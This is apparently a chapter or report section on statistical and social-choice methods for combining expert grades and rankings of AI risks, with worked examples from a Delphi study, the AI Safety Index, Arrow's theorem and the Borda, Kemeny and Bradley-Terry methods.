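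Two risks can have the same mean score but different chances of catastrophe. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both score 3.49 on a 1-to-5 scale, but the panel put their chances of catastrophe at 21.5% and 16.6%. If the mean is the average of the five levels weighted by the panel's probabilities, the outcomes short of catastrophe must average about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities and 3.19 for competition. That would mean the panel thought competition was less likely to end in catastrophe but somewhat worse otherwise, and these differences cancel out in the mean.

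Dangerous capabilities and competition differ in their estimated dollar losses, which their mean scores don't show. If each catastrophe costs $100 billion, catastrophic outcomes add $21.5 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $16.6 billion to the expected loss from competition. If a "severe" outcome costs $1 billion, all the outcomes below catastrophic together add less than $1 billion to either. The expected loss from dangerous capabilities would then be about 30% higher. The evidence for a real difference is weak, however, because the 95% intervals overlap and different groups of panellists rated the two risks.

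For questions with verbal labels, such as how vulnerable AI users are to each risk, Saeri and colleagues reported medians. They counted the panel as agreeing if more than 60% of the answers equalled the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. The panel agreed in 81% of cases where the median was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that about half the panel or more answered 5. A median of 3 is possible even if almost nobody answered 3, so a middling median may just mean that the panel is divided.

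### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages reviewers' letter grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, grouped into six domains. For the final score, each reviewer gives a company one letter per domain rather than one per indicator, judging the company against an absolute standard and deciding how much weight each indicator deserves. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

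The numbers come from the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. These were the results, with the grades for two of the six domains:

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential Safety | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
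| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Here a high score means good safety practices, whereas in the invented panel it means high risk.

Averaging these letters assumes that moving from a D to a C is worth as much as moving from a B to an A. It is hard to say whether that's true of safety practices. A company's first written safety framework may prevent more harm than a revision of the best company's framework, or it may prevent none because nobody follows it. The scale is also uneven at the bottom, where a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, while most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. A reviewer who chooses an F over a D- therefore lowers the average about twice as much as one who chooses a C over a C+.

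Averaging across domains also lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing offsets its D+ for Existential Safety, which covers efforts to prevent catastrophes such as losing control of advanced AI. All nine scores are consistent with giving the six domains equal weight. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so under equal weights an Existential Safety indicator counts, on average, two and a half times as much as an Information Sharing indicator.

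Whether strengths should offset weaknesses depends on what readers want from the index. An overall average suits the Institute's aims of making companies comparable and pressing them to improve. A government deciding whether a company can safely build a much more powerful system would be better off looking at the weakest domain, where no company scored above a D+.

The average also treats every letter as a measure of the same thing, although the reviewers had more information about some companies than others. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey. These four companies also have the lowest scores. They may have worse safety practices, or practices that the reviewers couldn't see, and a low grade doesn't distinguish between these. This may be acceptable for a public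 index, since secrecy about safety is arguably a fault in itself, but it makes the scores less useful as estimates of what the companies do.

The published letters are the averages rounded down, so Anthropic gets a C+ for 2.66 even though a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ only 2.3. If the averages were rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would get a better letter, and only one company, Mistral, would fail instead of three. Rounding down also explains why Z.ai's score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's, even though Alibaba Cloud's letters are at least as good in all six domains and better in one. An F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7, so two companies with the same letter may have quite different averages.

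Because the individual grades are confidential, an outsider can't work out the medians or tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a split between Bs and Ds. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about powerful companies. The Institute could keep that benefit and still publish the median and the range for each company and domain, as long as these don't reveal who gave which grade.

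### Collective answers that contradict each other

So far each item has had a single question. When a panel answers several linked questions, combining the answers one question at a time can produce results that cannot all be true.

In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP. GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers, and each expert's forecasts satisfy this equation.

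| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Although nobody on the panel made a mistake, the median output per worker times the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, while the median GDP is €2,900 billion. The means don't multiply to the mean GDP either, since the mean output per worker of €103,000 times the mean of 30 million workers is €3,090 billion.

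Dietrich and List prove that the trouble goes beyond these two rules. They list six things we might want from any rule:

- it works for every set of consistent answers
- its results are consistent
- it treats all panellists alike
- it favours neither side when the panel is divided between two views
- it settles each question using only the answers to that question
- its result stays the same if one more panellist comes to agree with it

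When three or more questions are linked in the way that output, workers and GDP are, no rule can do all six. (The mean fails the last one even for a single question. If half the panel says 10 and half says 20, the mean is 15, but if one panellist then switches to 15, the mean changes.)

The medians are consistent with each other if the panellists can be put in one order, from lowest answer to highest, that holds for every question. One panellist is then in the middle on every question, and the medians are that person's answers. This might happen on an AI panel where the pessimists are pessimistic about everything. The condition fails in the GDP example because Expert 2 gives the lowest figure for output per worker and the highest for the number of workers.

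Otherwise the organiser has to give something up, and Dietrich and List suggest dropping the requirement to settle each question separately. The organiser picks some questions as premises, takes the median answer to each, and calculates the other answers from those medians. In the example, the premises could be output per worker and the number of workers, which gives a GDP of €2,756 billion. The results are always consistent with each other, but they depend on which questions the organiser picked. For a complex system such as the economy or the climate, it may not be clear which quantities are basic and which follow from them.

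A panel on AI risk runs into this as soon as it asks about both likelihood and severity. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone will misuse a model in a serious attack, and the number of deaths if that happens:

| | Chance of an attack | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Expert B | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Expert C | 2% | 50 | 1 |
| Median | 20% | 50 | 4 |

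A 20% chance of 50 deaths is 10 expected deaths, but the median of the experts' individual figures for expected deaths is 4. If the limit were 5 expected deaths, the model would exceed it under the first calculation but not the second.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the same problem in a panel of four AI systems that judged 378 actions in a wargame-like exercise. For each action, every judge set a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier was at least as high as the difficulty. Epstein combined the judges' numbers by taking the median, because wargame designers recommend it for groups of fewer than about twenty to limit the influence of extreme views. At first he took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately.

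On one action the four judges gave these answers:

| Difficulty | Modifier | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +3 | 50% |
| 11 | +3 | 65% |
| 17 | +9 | 65% |
| 12 | +6 | 75% |

The judges who chose difficulties of 11 and 17 agree completely about the chance of success, even though their difficulties are far apart, because the one with the higher difficulty also gave a larger modifier. The separate medians are 13 and +4.5, a pair that no judge gave. Epstein instead converted each judge's pair into a chance of success and took the median of those. The two methods gave different results for 307 of the 378 actions, by about 2 points of difficulty on average. The exercise has no correct answers, so this doesn't prove that the second method is more accurate, but it does avoid counting judges as disagreeing when they only split the same chance of success differently between difficulty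 and modifier.

Dietrich and List's remedy combines the experts' judgments of each part, then calculates the whole. Epstein's calculates the whole for each expert, then combines the results. For the three experts above, Dietrich and List's remedy gives 10 expected deaths and Epstein's gives 4.

Epstein's approach looks better when each expert's answers only make sense together. Expert A may have in mind a common, small attack and Expert B a rarer, larger one, in which case combining B's 20% with C's 50 deaths describes an attack that nobody predicted. Combining the parts first makes more sense when the experts know about different parts, for example when some study how often criminals attack and others study how much damage attacks do. An expert's figure for the whole then includes a guess about something they don't know much about, and the organiser can get a better answer by asking each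 group only about its own subject.

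## Combining rankings

P is the riskiest of the four models in the invented panel by mean grade. If the organiser keeps only each expert's ranking of the models, Q comes first instead. Combining the experts' rankings into one is called ranking aggregation, and, as with grades, there are several rules for doing it.

### Where the rankings come from

An organiser can ask panellists to rank the items, or can work out each panellist's ranking from their grades. Asking takes more of the panellists' time, but they may be better at ranking than at grading. *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings* (Lee, Steyvers and Miller, 2014) points out that people can rank New York, Chicago, San Diego and Nashville by population more easily and reliably than they can estimate the populations.

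Orders that come from grades often contain ties. Each of the five experts happened to give the four models four different grades, so their orders are complete:

| Panellists | Riskiest to least risky |
|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | P, Q, R, S |
| E3 and E5 | Q, P, R, S |
| E4 | Q, P, S, R |

Ties are unavoidable when there are more risks than grades. If a panellist grades 24 risks from 1 to 5, at least 46 of the 276 pairs will be tied, and probably many more, since hardly anyone spreads their grades evenly. The organiser can count a tie as half a win for each risk or ask the panellist to break it. But a panellist who sees no difference between two risks can only guess, so it's usually better to leave the tie.

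### Borda points and majorities

The *Borda count*, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each item points for its position in each ranking. With four models, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. Q gets 13 points, P gets 12, R gets 4 and S gets 1.

The points a model gets from an expert equal the number of other models that the expert ranks below it. The Borda totals are therefore also the row totals of this table, which shows how many experts rank the model on the left above the model at the top:

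| | P | Q | R | S | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Q | 3 | – | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| R | 0 | 0 | – | 4 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

*Pairwise majority* uses the same table but compares items two at a time, ranking one above another if more than half of the panel does. Q beats P by three experts to two, P and Q each beat R and S unanimously, and R beats S by four to one. The resulting order is again Q, P, R, S. An item that beats every other item, as Q does, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

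P has the higher mean because E1 and E2 each graded it two points above Q, while the other three experts each graded Q only one point above P. This leaves P one point ahead in total. The rankings count each expert's preference equally, so Q wins by three to two. If E1 and E2 had given Q a 4 instead of a 3, their rankings would be the same, but Q's mean would rise to 4.2 and both methods would put Q first.

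It's right to ignore the size of the gap if E1 and E2 just use the ends of the scale more freely than their colleagues, but not if they have good evidence that the gap is that large.

The Borda count and pairwise majority can also disagree. Suppose P's developer releases a slightly safer version of P, and every expert ranks it directly below P. With five models, first place earns 4 points. P now gets 17 points and Q gets 16, so P comes first, although no expert has changed their mind about P and Q. If all the experts had ranked the new version last, Q would have stayed ahead by 18 to 17. Developers often release several versions of the same model, so an organiser who uses the Borda count should decide beforehand which versions count as separate items. Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because Q still beats P by three to two.

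### Kemeny's rule

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the collective order that has the fewest disagreements with the panellists' orders. Each pair of items that a panellist puts the other way round counts as one disagreement. The order Q, P, R, S has three disagreements with the invented panel, because E1 and E2 put P above Q, and E4 puts S above R. The order P, Q, R, S has four, because E3, E4 and E5 put Q above P, and E4 puts S above R. All other orders have more than three, so *Kemeny's rule* also chooses Q, P, R, S.

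There is a good argument for the rule if the models have a true order and panellists make random mistakes when comparing them. Suppose each panellist compares the models pair by pair, gets each pair right with a probability of 70%, and starts again if the answers contradict each other. The true order that makes the panel's rankings most probable is then the one with the fewest disagreements, because each further disagreement multiplies their probability by 0.3/0.7. The five experts' rankings are therefore about 2.3 times as probable if the true order is Q, P, R, S as if it is P, Q, R, S. This favours Q, but not by much, and the argument assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently.

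Kemeny's rule takes more computation than the Borda count because it looks for the best of all possible orders. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study in about 6 × 10²³. Software can often find the best order without trying them all, though no known method is fast in every case.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose three experts rank models T, U and V. One expert thinks mainly about cyberattacks, another about biological weapons and another about fraud.

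| Expert's main concern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | T | U | V |
| Biological weapons | U | V | T |
| Fraud | V | T | U |

Two of the three experts rank T above U, two rank U above V, and two rank V above T. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever model a regulator examines, a majority of the panel will think a different one is riskier.

The Borda count gives all three models 3 points, and Kemeny's rule gives a tie between three orders with four disagreements each. A tie is reasonable here, because the rankings give no reason to prefer one model to another. The organiser would learn more by asking for a separate ranking for each kind of misuse. With an odd number of experts and no ties in their rankings, three models can form a cycle like this only if each one comes last of the three in at least one expert's ranking.

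In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty isn't limited to majorities. With three or more items, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- it produces a consistent order, possibly with ties, whatever rankings the panellists submit
- if every panellist ranks one item above another, the collective order does too
- the collective order of any two items depends only on how each panellist orders those two
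- no panellist's ranking decides the result regardless of what the others think

Pairwise majority breaks the first condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count and Kemeny's rule break the third condition. In the Borda example with five models, the order of P and Q depended on where the experts ranked the new version.

*Arrow's theorem* shows that every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions for some possible set of rankings. An organiser therefore can't find a rule with no drawbacks, and should choose one before seeing the rankings. But the sets where a rule fails a condition may be nothing like the one a panel submits, so the theorem doesn't make every collective ranking arbitrary. For the five experts and four models, the Borda count, pairwise majority and Kemeny's rule all give the same order.

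The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. Means and medians can't produce cycles, because each item gets a single combined grade and grades can always be put in order. But using them requires assuming that a 4 from one panellist means the same as a 4 from another.

A panel trying to find the riskiest model can probably give up the third condition most easily. If E1 ranks two other models between P and Q, that is some evidence that E1 thinks P and Q are far apart in risk. The evidence is weak, though, because it depends on which other models are on the list.

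### Estimating a strength for each item

The *Bradley-Terry model* treats rankings as noisy evidence about a hidden quantity. Every item *i* has a positive strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that a panellist ranks item *i* above item *j* is

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

If Q has a strength of 3 and P a strength of 2, a panellist will rank Q above P with a probability of 3/5. The organiser looks for the strengths that make the panel's actual comparisons most probable. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same probability.

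The *Plackett-Luce model* extends this to whole rankings. It treats a panellist as choosing the top item with a probability proportional to its strength, then choosing each later item the same way from those that remain. The probability of the ranking Q, P, R is *s*(Q) / (*s*(Q) + *s*(P) + *s*(R)) × *s*(P) / (*s*(P) + *s*(R)).

*ProReviewer* (2026) compares AI systems for reviewing scientific papers. It counts a tie as half a win for each side and converts the strengths to a scale on which a 400-point gap means a tenfold ratio of strengths. On how easily a reader can verify the reviews, the top two systems score 1158 (95% interval 1055 to 1261) and 1149 (1102 to 1205). The 9-point gap means the leader would win only about 51% of comparisons between the two. Given this small gap and the wide intervals, a plain ranking would make the difference between first and second place look far more certain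 than it is.

For the invented panel, the method estimates that P and Q have an infinite lead over R and S. All five experts rank P and Q above R and S, so a larger estimated lead always fits the rankings better. An analyst can get a finite estimate by adding a few imaginary comparisons that go the other way, but the size of the lead then depends on how many they add.

A strength measures how consistently panellists put one item above another, not how dangerous the item is. If every panellist thought Q was very slightly riskier than R, the estimated gap between the two strengths would be just as large as if they all thought Q was a thousand times riskier.

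*Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each comparison is independent of the others, but comparisons taken from one expert's ranking aren't. A ranking of four models contains six comparisons, and an expert who puts P above Q and Q above R has to put P above R. An analyst who treats all six as independent evidence will be too confident in the result. Resampling whole panellists rather than single comparisons is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty.

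### Experts who judge only some of the items

Experts in the Delphi study rated only the risks they knew, so their rankings are incomplete. Simple point totals can then mislead, because a risk that many experts judge gets more points than one that few judge.

Averaging the points doesn't fix this. Suppose four experts know only P and Q and rank Q above P, while four others know only R and S and rank R above S. Q and R both average 1 point, and P and S both average 0. R then looks riskier than P, although no expert has compared them.

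Pairwise models handle missing comparisons better, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Suppose eight experts know about both cyberattacks and disinformation, and six of them think cyberattacks are worse. Nine other experts know about both disinformation and job losses, and six of them think disinformation is worse. The estimated strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1 for the first pair and 2 to 1 for the second. The estimated strength of cyberattacks is therefore six times that of job losses, so the model predicts that six experts in seven would think cyberattacks are worse, even though no expert was asked to compare the two. The prediction relies on both groups seeing disinformation in roughly the same way. For the eight experts who know only P and Q or only R and S, the model can't rank all four items together, because no comparison links the two pairs.

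Comparing risks within each person's answers also helps when different people judge different risks. A panellist who is unusually worried about everything raises the mean severity of every risk they rate, but this doesn't change how they order those risks. A panellist who is worried mainly about their own field still distorts the result. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether experts who rated two or more of the three risks tied at 3.49 tend to put one above the others.

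If panellists can judge any item, the organiser can decide who ranks what. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, study online courses in which each student ranks a small bundle of other students' exam papers, typically six. Each exam paper appears in the same number of bundles, and the papers are assigned at random so that none systematically faces stronger competition. The Borda count was the best of a broad class of simple rules when students graded without mistakes, and close to the best when they made some. The US National Science Foundation used a similar method in 2013 to evaluate some research proposals.

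The Borda count hides some disagreement. Suppose experts rank papers in bundles of six, with 6 points for first place down to 1 for sixth. A paper that comes first once, second four times and fifth once gets 28 points, and so does a paper that comes second four times and third twice. If the items were AI models and first place meant the most dangerous, a regulator might want to know why one expert ranked a model first and another ranked it fifth.

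### How often a combined ranking beats its members

Lee and colleagues tested combined rankings from students at the University of California, Irvine, on 23 tasks with known answers. In one task, 26 students tried to put the 44 US presidents in chronological order. Most of the other tasks had ten items, such as cities to rank by population or rivers to rank by length. In four tasks, students predicted how sports teams or the contestants in a reality show would finish. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by counting the swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn a ranking into the correct one.

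The Borda count and a statistical model both typically did better than 80 to 90% of the students. For the presidents, both did as well as the best students. On a few tasks, including European city populations and the order of the Ten Commandments, a sizeable group of students beat the statistical model.

The predictions are closer to what a risk panel does. Most individuals' predicted rankings were little better than chance, but the combined rankings did relatively well. The statistical model was always among the best performers, and for the American football teams it did better than every participant. It also did better than the Borda count on all four predictions, although Lee and colleagues call the overall evidence that it is superior far from definitive.

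Their model, like Bradley-Terry, gives each item a position on a hidden line. It also estimates how large each person's errors are, and gives more weight to people whose errors seem small. It can do this without knowing the right answers, because people who know the order tend to agree, while people who guess tend to be wrong in different ways. For the presidents, the correlation between estimated expertise and actual accuracy was 0.95.

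This weighting could make an AI risk panel's combined ranking worse. Panellists may agree because they share a mistake, and the model would treat their agreement as a sign of expertise. The plain Borda count at least gives everyone equal weight. The experiments support combining rankings, but they are weaker evidence that it will work equally well for specialists who each know part of the list, because the students tested ranked every item.

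### Short lists instead of full rankings

Ranking 24 risks is tedious, so large surveys often ask only for the top few. For its *Future Risks Report* (2025), the insurer AXA asked respondents to choose five of 25 risks. A first choice was worth 5 points, a second choice 4, and so on. AI and big data came fourth among 3,595 experts, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. The report uses "expert" loosely, since 82% of them worked at AXA and the survey included all staff, whatever their speciality.

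A short list can miss a risk that many people consider fairly serious. If only each respondent's top five risks earn points, with 5 for first place, a risk that everyone ranks sixth gets none. A risk that a fifth of respondents rank first and everyone else ranks last averages 1 point.

In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the experts put AI and big data at the top of their ranking for the first time. A risk can rise because people worry less about the ones above it, so this doesn't necessarily mean the experts thought AI had become more dangerous. The list had also shrunk from 25 risks to 20.

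*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures to reduce risks from AI. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would be effective in each of four areas of risk, and also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. The survey is about remedies rather than dangers, and it dates from the time of GPT-4o, but it shows how much the form of the question can matter.

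| Measure | Agreed it would be effective (range over four areas) | Chose it among their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 54% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 41–61% | 46% |
| Advanced access for vetted outside researchers | 66–82% | 39% |

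Experts rated incident reporting highest overall but chose audits most often. The two rankings differ more further down. Prohibiting high-stakes uses ranked between 19th and 24th of the 27 measures in each area by agreement, but sixth by number of choices. Advanced access for researchers had the highest agreement of any measure for reducing bias and discrimination, but ranked only 14th by number of choices.

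The ratings and rankings may differ partly because they came from different questions. A measure can be effective by itself but add little to a list that already contains similar ones. For example, an expert who has chosen independent audits may see less need for researcher access. Uuk and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but warn that the survey was complex and some of the differences may just be inconsistent answers. An organiser who wants to compare ratings with rankings should therefore ask panellists to rank the items on the same quantity they rated.

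## Which tells more, scores or rankings

An organiser who sees only the five experts' rankings can't tell whether P or Q needs extra safeguards. We can check this by keeping the rankings and changing the grades behind them. Give each expert's riskiest model a 4, the next a 3, then a 2 and a 1. Or start one step higher, with 5, 4, 3 and 2. The mean grades are then:

| Grades behind the rankings | P | Q | R | S |
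|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' own | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The threshold for safeguards is 4. Only P reaches it with the experts' own grades. No model reaches it with grades of 4, 3, 2 and 1, while both P and Q do with grades of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The rankings are consistent with all three sets of grades, so a decision that depends on a threshold needs grades or probabilities.

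It is harder to say whether grades or rankings are better for a decision about order. Grades contain a ranking and also show the size of each gap, but the sizes help only if a two-step gap from E1 means roughly as much as a two-step gap from E3. Wang and Shah describe a widespread belief that nobody can rely on this, and that only the ranking in a set of scores is worth keeping.

### Counting the possible answers

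An expert who grades four models on a five-grade scale can give 5⁴ = 625 different answers. There are only 24 ways to rank four models without ties, and 75 with ties. As the number of items grows, though, the number of rankings grows faster:

| Items | Possible sets of grades | Possible rankings without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 24 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 40,320 |
| 11 | 49 million | 40 million |
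| 12 | 244 million | 479 million |
| 24 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.2 × 10²³ |

For 12 or more items, there are more possible rankings than possible sets of grades. For the 24 risks in the Delphi study, there are about ten million times as many. Grades can't express a strict ranking of six or more items, because at least two items must share a grade.

These counts put an upper limit on how much information an answer can contain, and the real amount may be far lower. An expert can divide 100 points among five grades for a single model in about 4.6 million ways, but nobody knows a model's risk that precisely. A reader learns nothing from a ranking of the 24 risks by someone who knows nothing about them, even though it is one of 6.2 × 10²³ possible rankings. Some of the variation in grades also comes from experts' differing personal standards, which give no information about the models.

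### Why grades can mislead about order

The main argument for rankings is that personal standards distort grades but leave each person's order intact. Morreau, in *Grading in Groups* (2016), gives an example in which two people, Jack and Jill, apply for the same job. Each has taken two tests. Jack has two Bs, while Jill has a B and a D, so Jack looks like the better candidate. But the two markers have very different standards. Mr Easy gives a B for anything from 60%, while Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for as much as 65%. The marks behind the grades could be these:

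| | Marked by Easy | Marked by Measly | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5% |

Jill's better mark is higher than Jack's better mark, and her worse mark is higher than his. If Easy and Measly compared notes, they would presumably prefer her, but an employer who sees only the grades would choose Jack.

Real people's standards can differ this much. Lyon and Morreau construct a similar reversal for two experts judging threats. One expert says "good chance" once the probability reaches 35%, the other only once it reaches 60%. Lyon and Morreau adapted these standards from Wallsten and colleagues' data on what people mean by such phrases.

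Morreau calls a rule for combining grades *sound* if its ranking agrees with the one the graders' precise opinions would have produced, for every set of opinions that could lie behind the grades, given what the organiser knows about the graders' standards.

A rule can be sound if the organiser knows that everyone has the same standards. In Morreau's example, an A covers opinions from 80 to 100%, a B 60 to 80%, a C 40 to 60%, a D 20 to 40% and an F anything lower. Two graders may give only an A, a C or an F, and the organiser reserves B and D for collective grades. If one grader gives an A and the other a C, the average of their opinions must lie between 60 and 80%, which is a B. An item with a higher collective grade than another therefore always has a higher average opinion too.

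At the opposite extreme, the organiser knows nothing about anyone's standards. E1's grades of 5 for P and 3 for Q could then mean a difference of 50 percentage points, or of half a percentage point if E1 uses 4 for a very narrow range. The organiser learns only that E1 thinks P is riskier. The grades therefore give no more information than a ranking, and Arrow's theorem about combining rankings applies again.

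Morreau uses this to prove that no rule is sound under such ignorance if it meets a few mild conditions. The rule must rank all the items, respect unanimous judgements, not always follow the same grader, and work for at least three items in whatever order each grader puts them. The proof also assumes that the opinions behind the grades use a scale of merit with no highest or lowest degree and always another degree between any two. The method for combining these opinions must compare two items using only what the graders think of those two. Morreau calls the assumptions about degrees of merit strong and psychologically unrealistic, but expects weaker ones to be enough.

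The theorem matters for any proposal to escape Arrow's result by switching from rankings to grades. For example, Boyer-Kassem (2026) suggests in *Theory choice with ordinal grading* that scientists should grade rival theories on each criterion and combine the grades by majority judgement. Morreau's argument implies that this helps only to the extent that the scientists mean similar things by their grades.

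Even if nobody knows anything about the experts' standards, the organiser can read each expert's ranking off the grades, apart from any ties, so collecting grades leaves the organiser no worse off than collecting rankings. The standards on an expert panel are also rarely a complete unknown. Written anchors, worked examples and a calibration session all narrow their range, although Morreau leaves open how much narrowing is enough. Lyon and Morreau add that soundness is a very demanding requirement, because a rule fails it if it can ever mislead. A panel may be able to tolerate an occasional reversal.

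### Correcting for personal standards

An organiser might adjust for how strict each expert is, most simply by subtracting each expert's average grade from all of that expert's grades. In the invented panel, E5's average is 3 and E3's is 2.5, so after the adjustment E5 no longer looks more worried than E3. But because all five experts graded all four models, every model's mean falls by the same amount. P stays 0.2 ahead of Q and the order of the models doesn't change, while the adjusted grades no longer show how high the experts rated the risk overall.

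The adjustment has a larger effect when different people grade different items, but it then needs enough grades from each person to distinguish a strict grader from one who happened to get safe items. Correcting more complicated distortions takes even more data. Wang and Shah quote the programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising the reviewers' scores and generally found that it did significant harm.

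### Scores with unknown distortions

Wang and Shah ask whether scores can be more informative than rankings even when no one tries to estimate how each reviewer distorts their scores. In their simplest case, two items are randomly assigned to two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so anyone relying on rankings alone can only guess which is better, with a 50% chance of being right.

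Picking the item with the higher score may be no better than guessing. If one reviewer is very lenient, that reviewer's item always wins, but it is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that for every rule that always gives the same answer to the same scores, there is a pair of reviewers for whom it does no better than guessing.

Their solution is to add an element of chance. If the two scores differ by *d*, the rule picks the item with the higher score with a probability of

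(1 + *w*(*d*)) / 2,

where *w* is a function that always increases with *d* but stays below 1, such as *d*/(1 + *d*). With that choice, a difference of 0 gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 75% chance, and a difference of 7 gives it about a 94% chance.

Wang and Shah illustrate the rule with two items whose true values are 4 and 7. Reviewer A would score them 1 and 5, and reviewer B would score them 6 and 8. There are two equally likely ways to assign them:

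| Assignment | Score of the worse item | Score of the better item | Difference | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the worse item, B the better | 1 | 8 | 7 | 93.75% |
| B gets the worse item, A the better | 6 | 5 | 1 | 25% |

The average chance of success is about 59%. Always picking the higher score would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, for an average of 50%.

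The rule works because both reviewers, however distorted their scales, would give the better item a higher score than the worse one. When the more generous reviewer gets the better item, the two scores are further apart than when that reviewer gets the worse item. The higher score is therefore somewhat more likely to belong to the better item when the difference is large, so the rule gives large differences more weight.

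Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists. They assume that each reviewer scores one randomly chosen pair of items and that every true order is equally likely beforehand. Their method keeps every comparison the reviewers made and uses the scores only to order neighbouring items that the comparisons leave undecided. Whatever the distortions in the scores, it is more likely to find the true order than any method that uses only rankings.

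This disproves the belief that scores add nothing when standards are unknown, but it doesn't show that they add much. If reviewer A reports the true values and reviewer B adds 1,000 to them, the differences in the two assignments are 1,003 and 997, so the chance of success is about 50.0002%.

The rule protects against distorted scales, but when scales are not distorted it does worse than picking the higher score. In one experiment, Wang and Shah draw the true values at random between 0 and 1. With *w*(*d*) = *d*/(1 + *d*), the rule is right about 55% of the time if one reviewer adds 1 to every score. If both reviewers report the true values, the rule is right only about 61% of the time, while picking the higher score would always be right. An organiser with good reason to think that standards are similar should just use the scores.

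The theorem doesn't settle the dispute between P and Q either. Wang and Shah's result for longer lists assumes that a reviewer's scale may be distorted but that the reviewer never gets the order of two items wrong. All five experts have compared P with Q, so they would all agree if that assumption held, but they disagree. The extra information in the scores is about items that nobody has compared. The Delphi study is closer to that case, but its experts chose which risks to rate, and the theorem requires random assignment.

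### Simulated panels with different standards

Lyon and Morreau simulate panels whose members make mistakes and have different standards. Each panel has to pick the ten most probable of 100 events. The program draws the events' true probabilities from a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, cut off at 0 and 100%. Each panellist estimates every probability with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 10 points, and converts the estimate to a grade on a scale with between two and ten grades. The panel picks the ten events with the highest median grades, breaking ties at random.

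The program sets the standards in three ways:

| Panel | How the program sets the standards | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Even shared standards | Everyone divides the scale into equal ranges, such as 0–20%, 20–40% and so on | Good |
| Different standards | The program draws random dividing points for each panellist separately | About as good |
| Arbitrary shared standards | The program draws one random set of dividing points for the whole panel | Clearly worse, except with two grades |

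Averaging the panellists' precise estimates gave the best results, but not by much. Using more than about five grades improved the results little, and Lyon and Morreau suggest, with reservations, that a panel of five to ten members using about five grades works well enough.

Surprisingly, panellists with random standards do as well as panellists who all divide the scale evenly. Lyon and Morreau don't claim to fully explain this, but they suggest that people with different standards collectively draw more distinctions. That can't fully explain the result, because a median grade can still take only as many values as there are grades.

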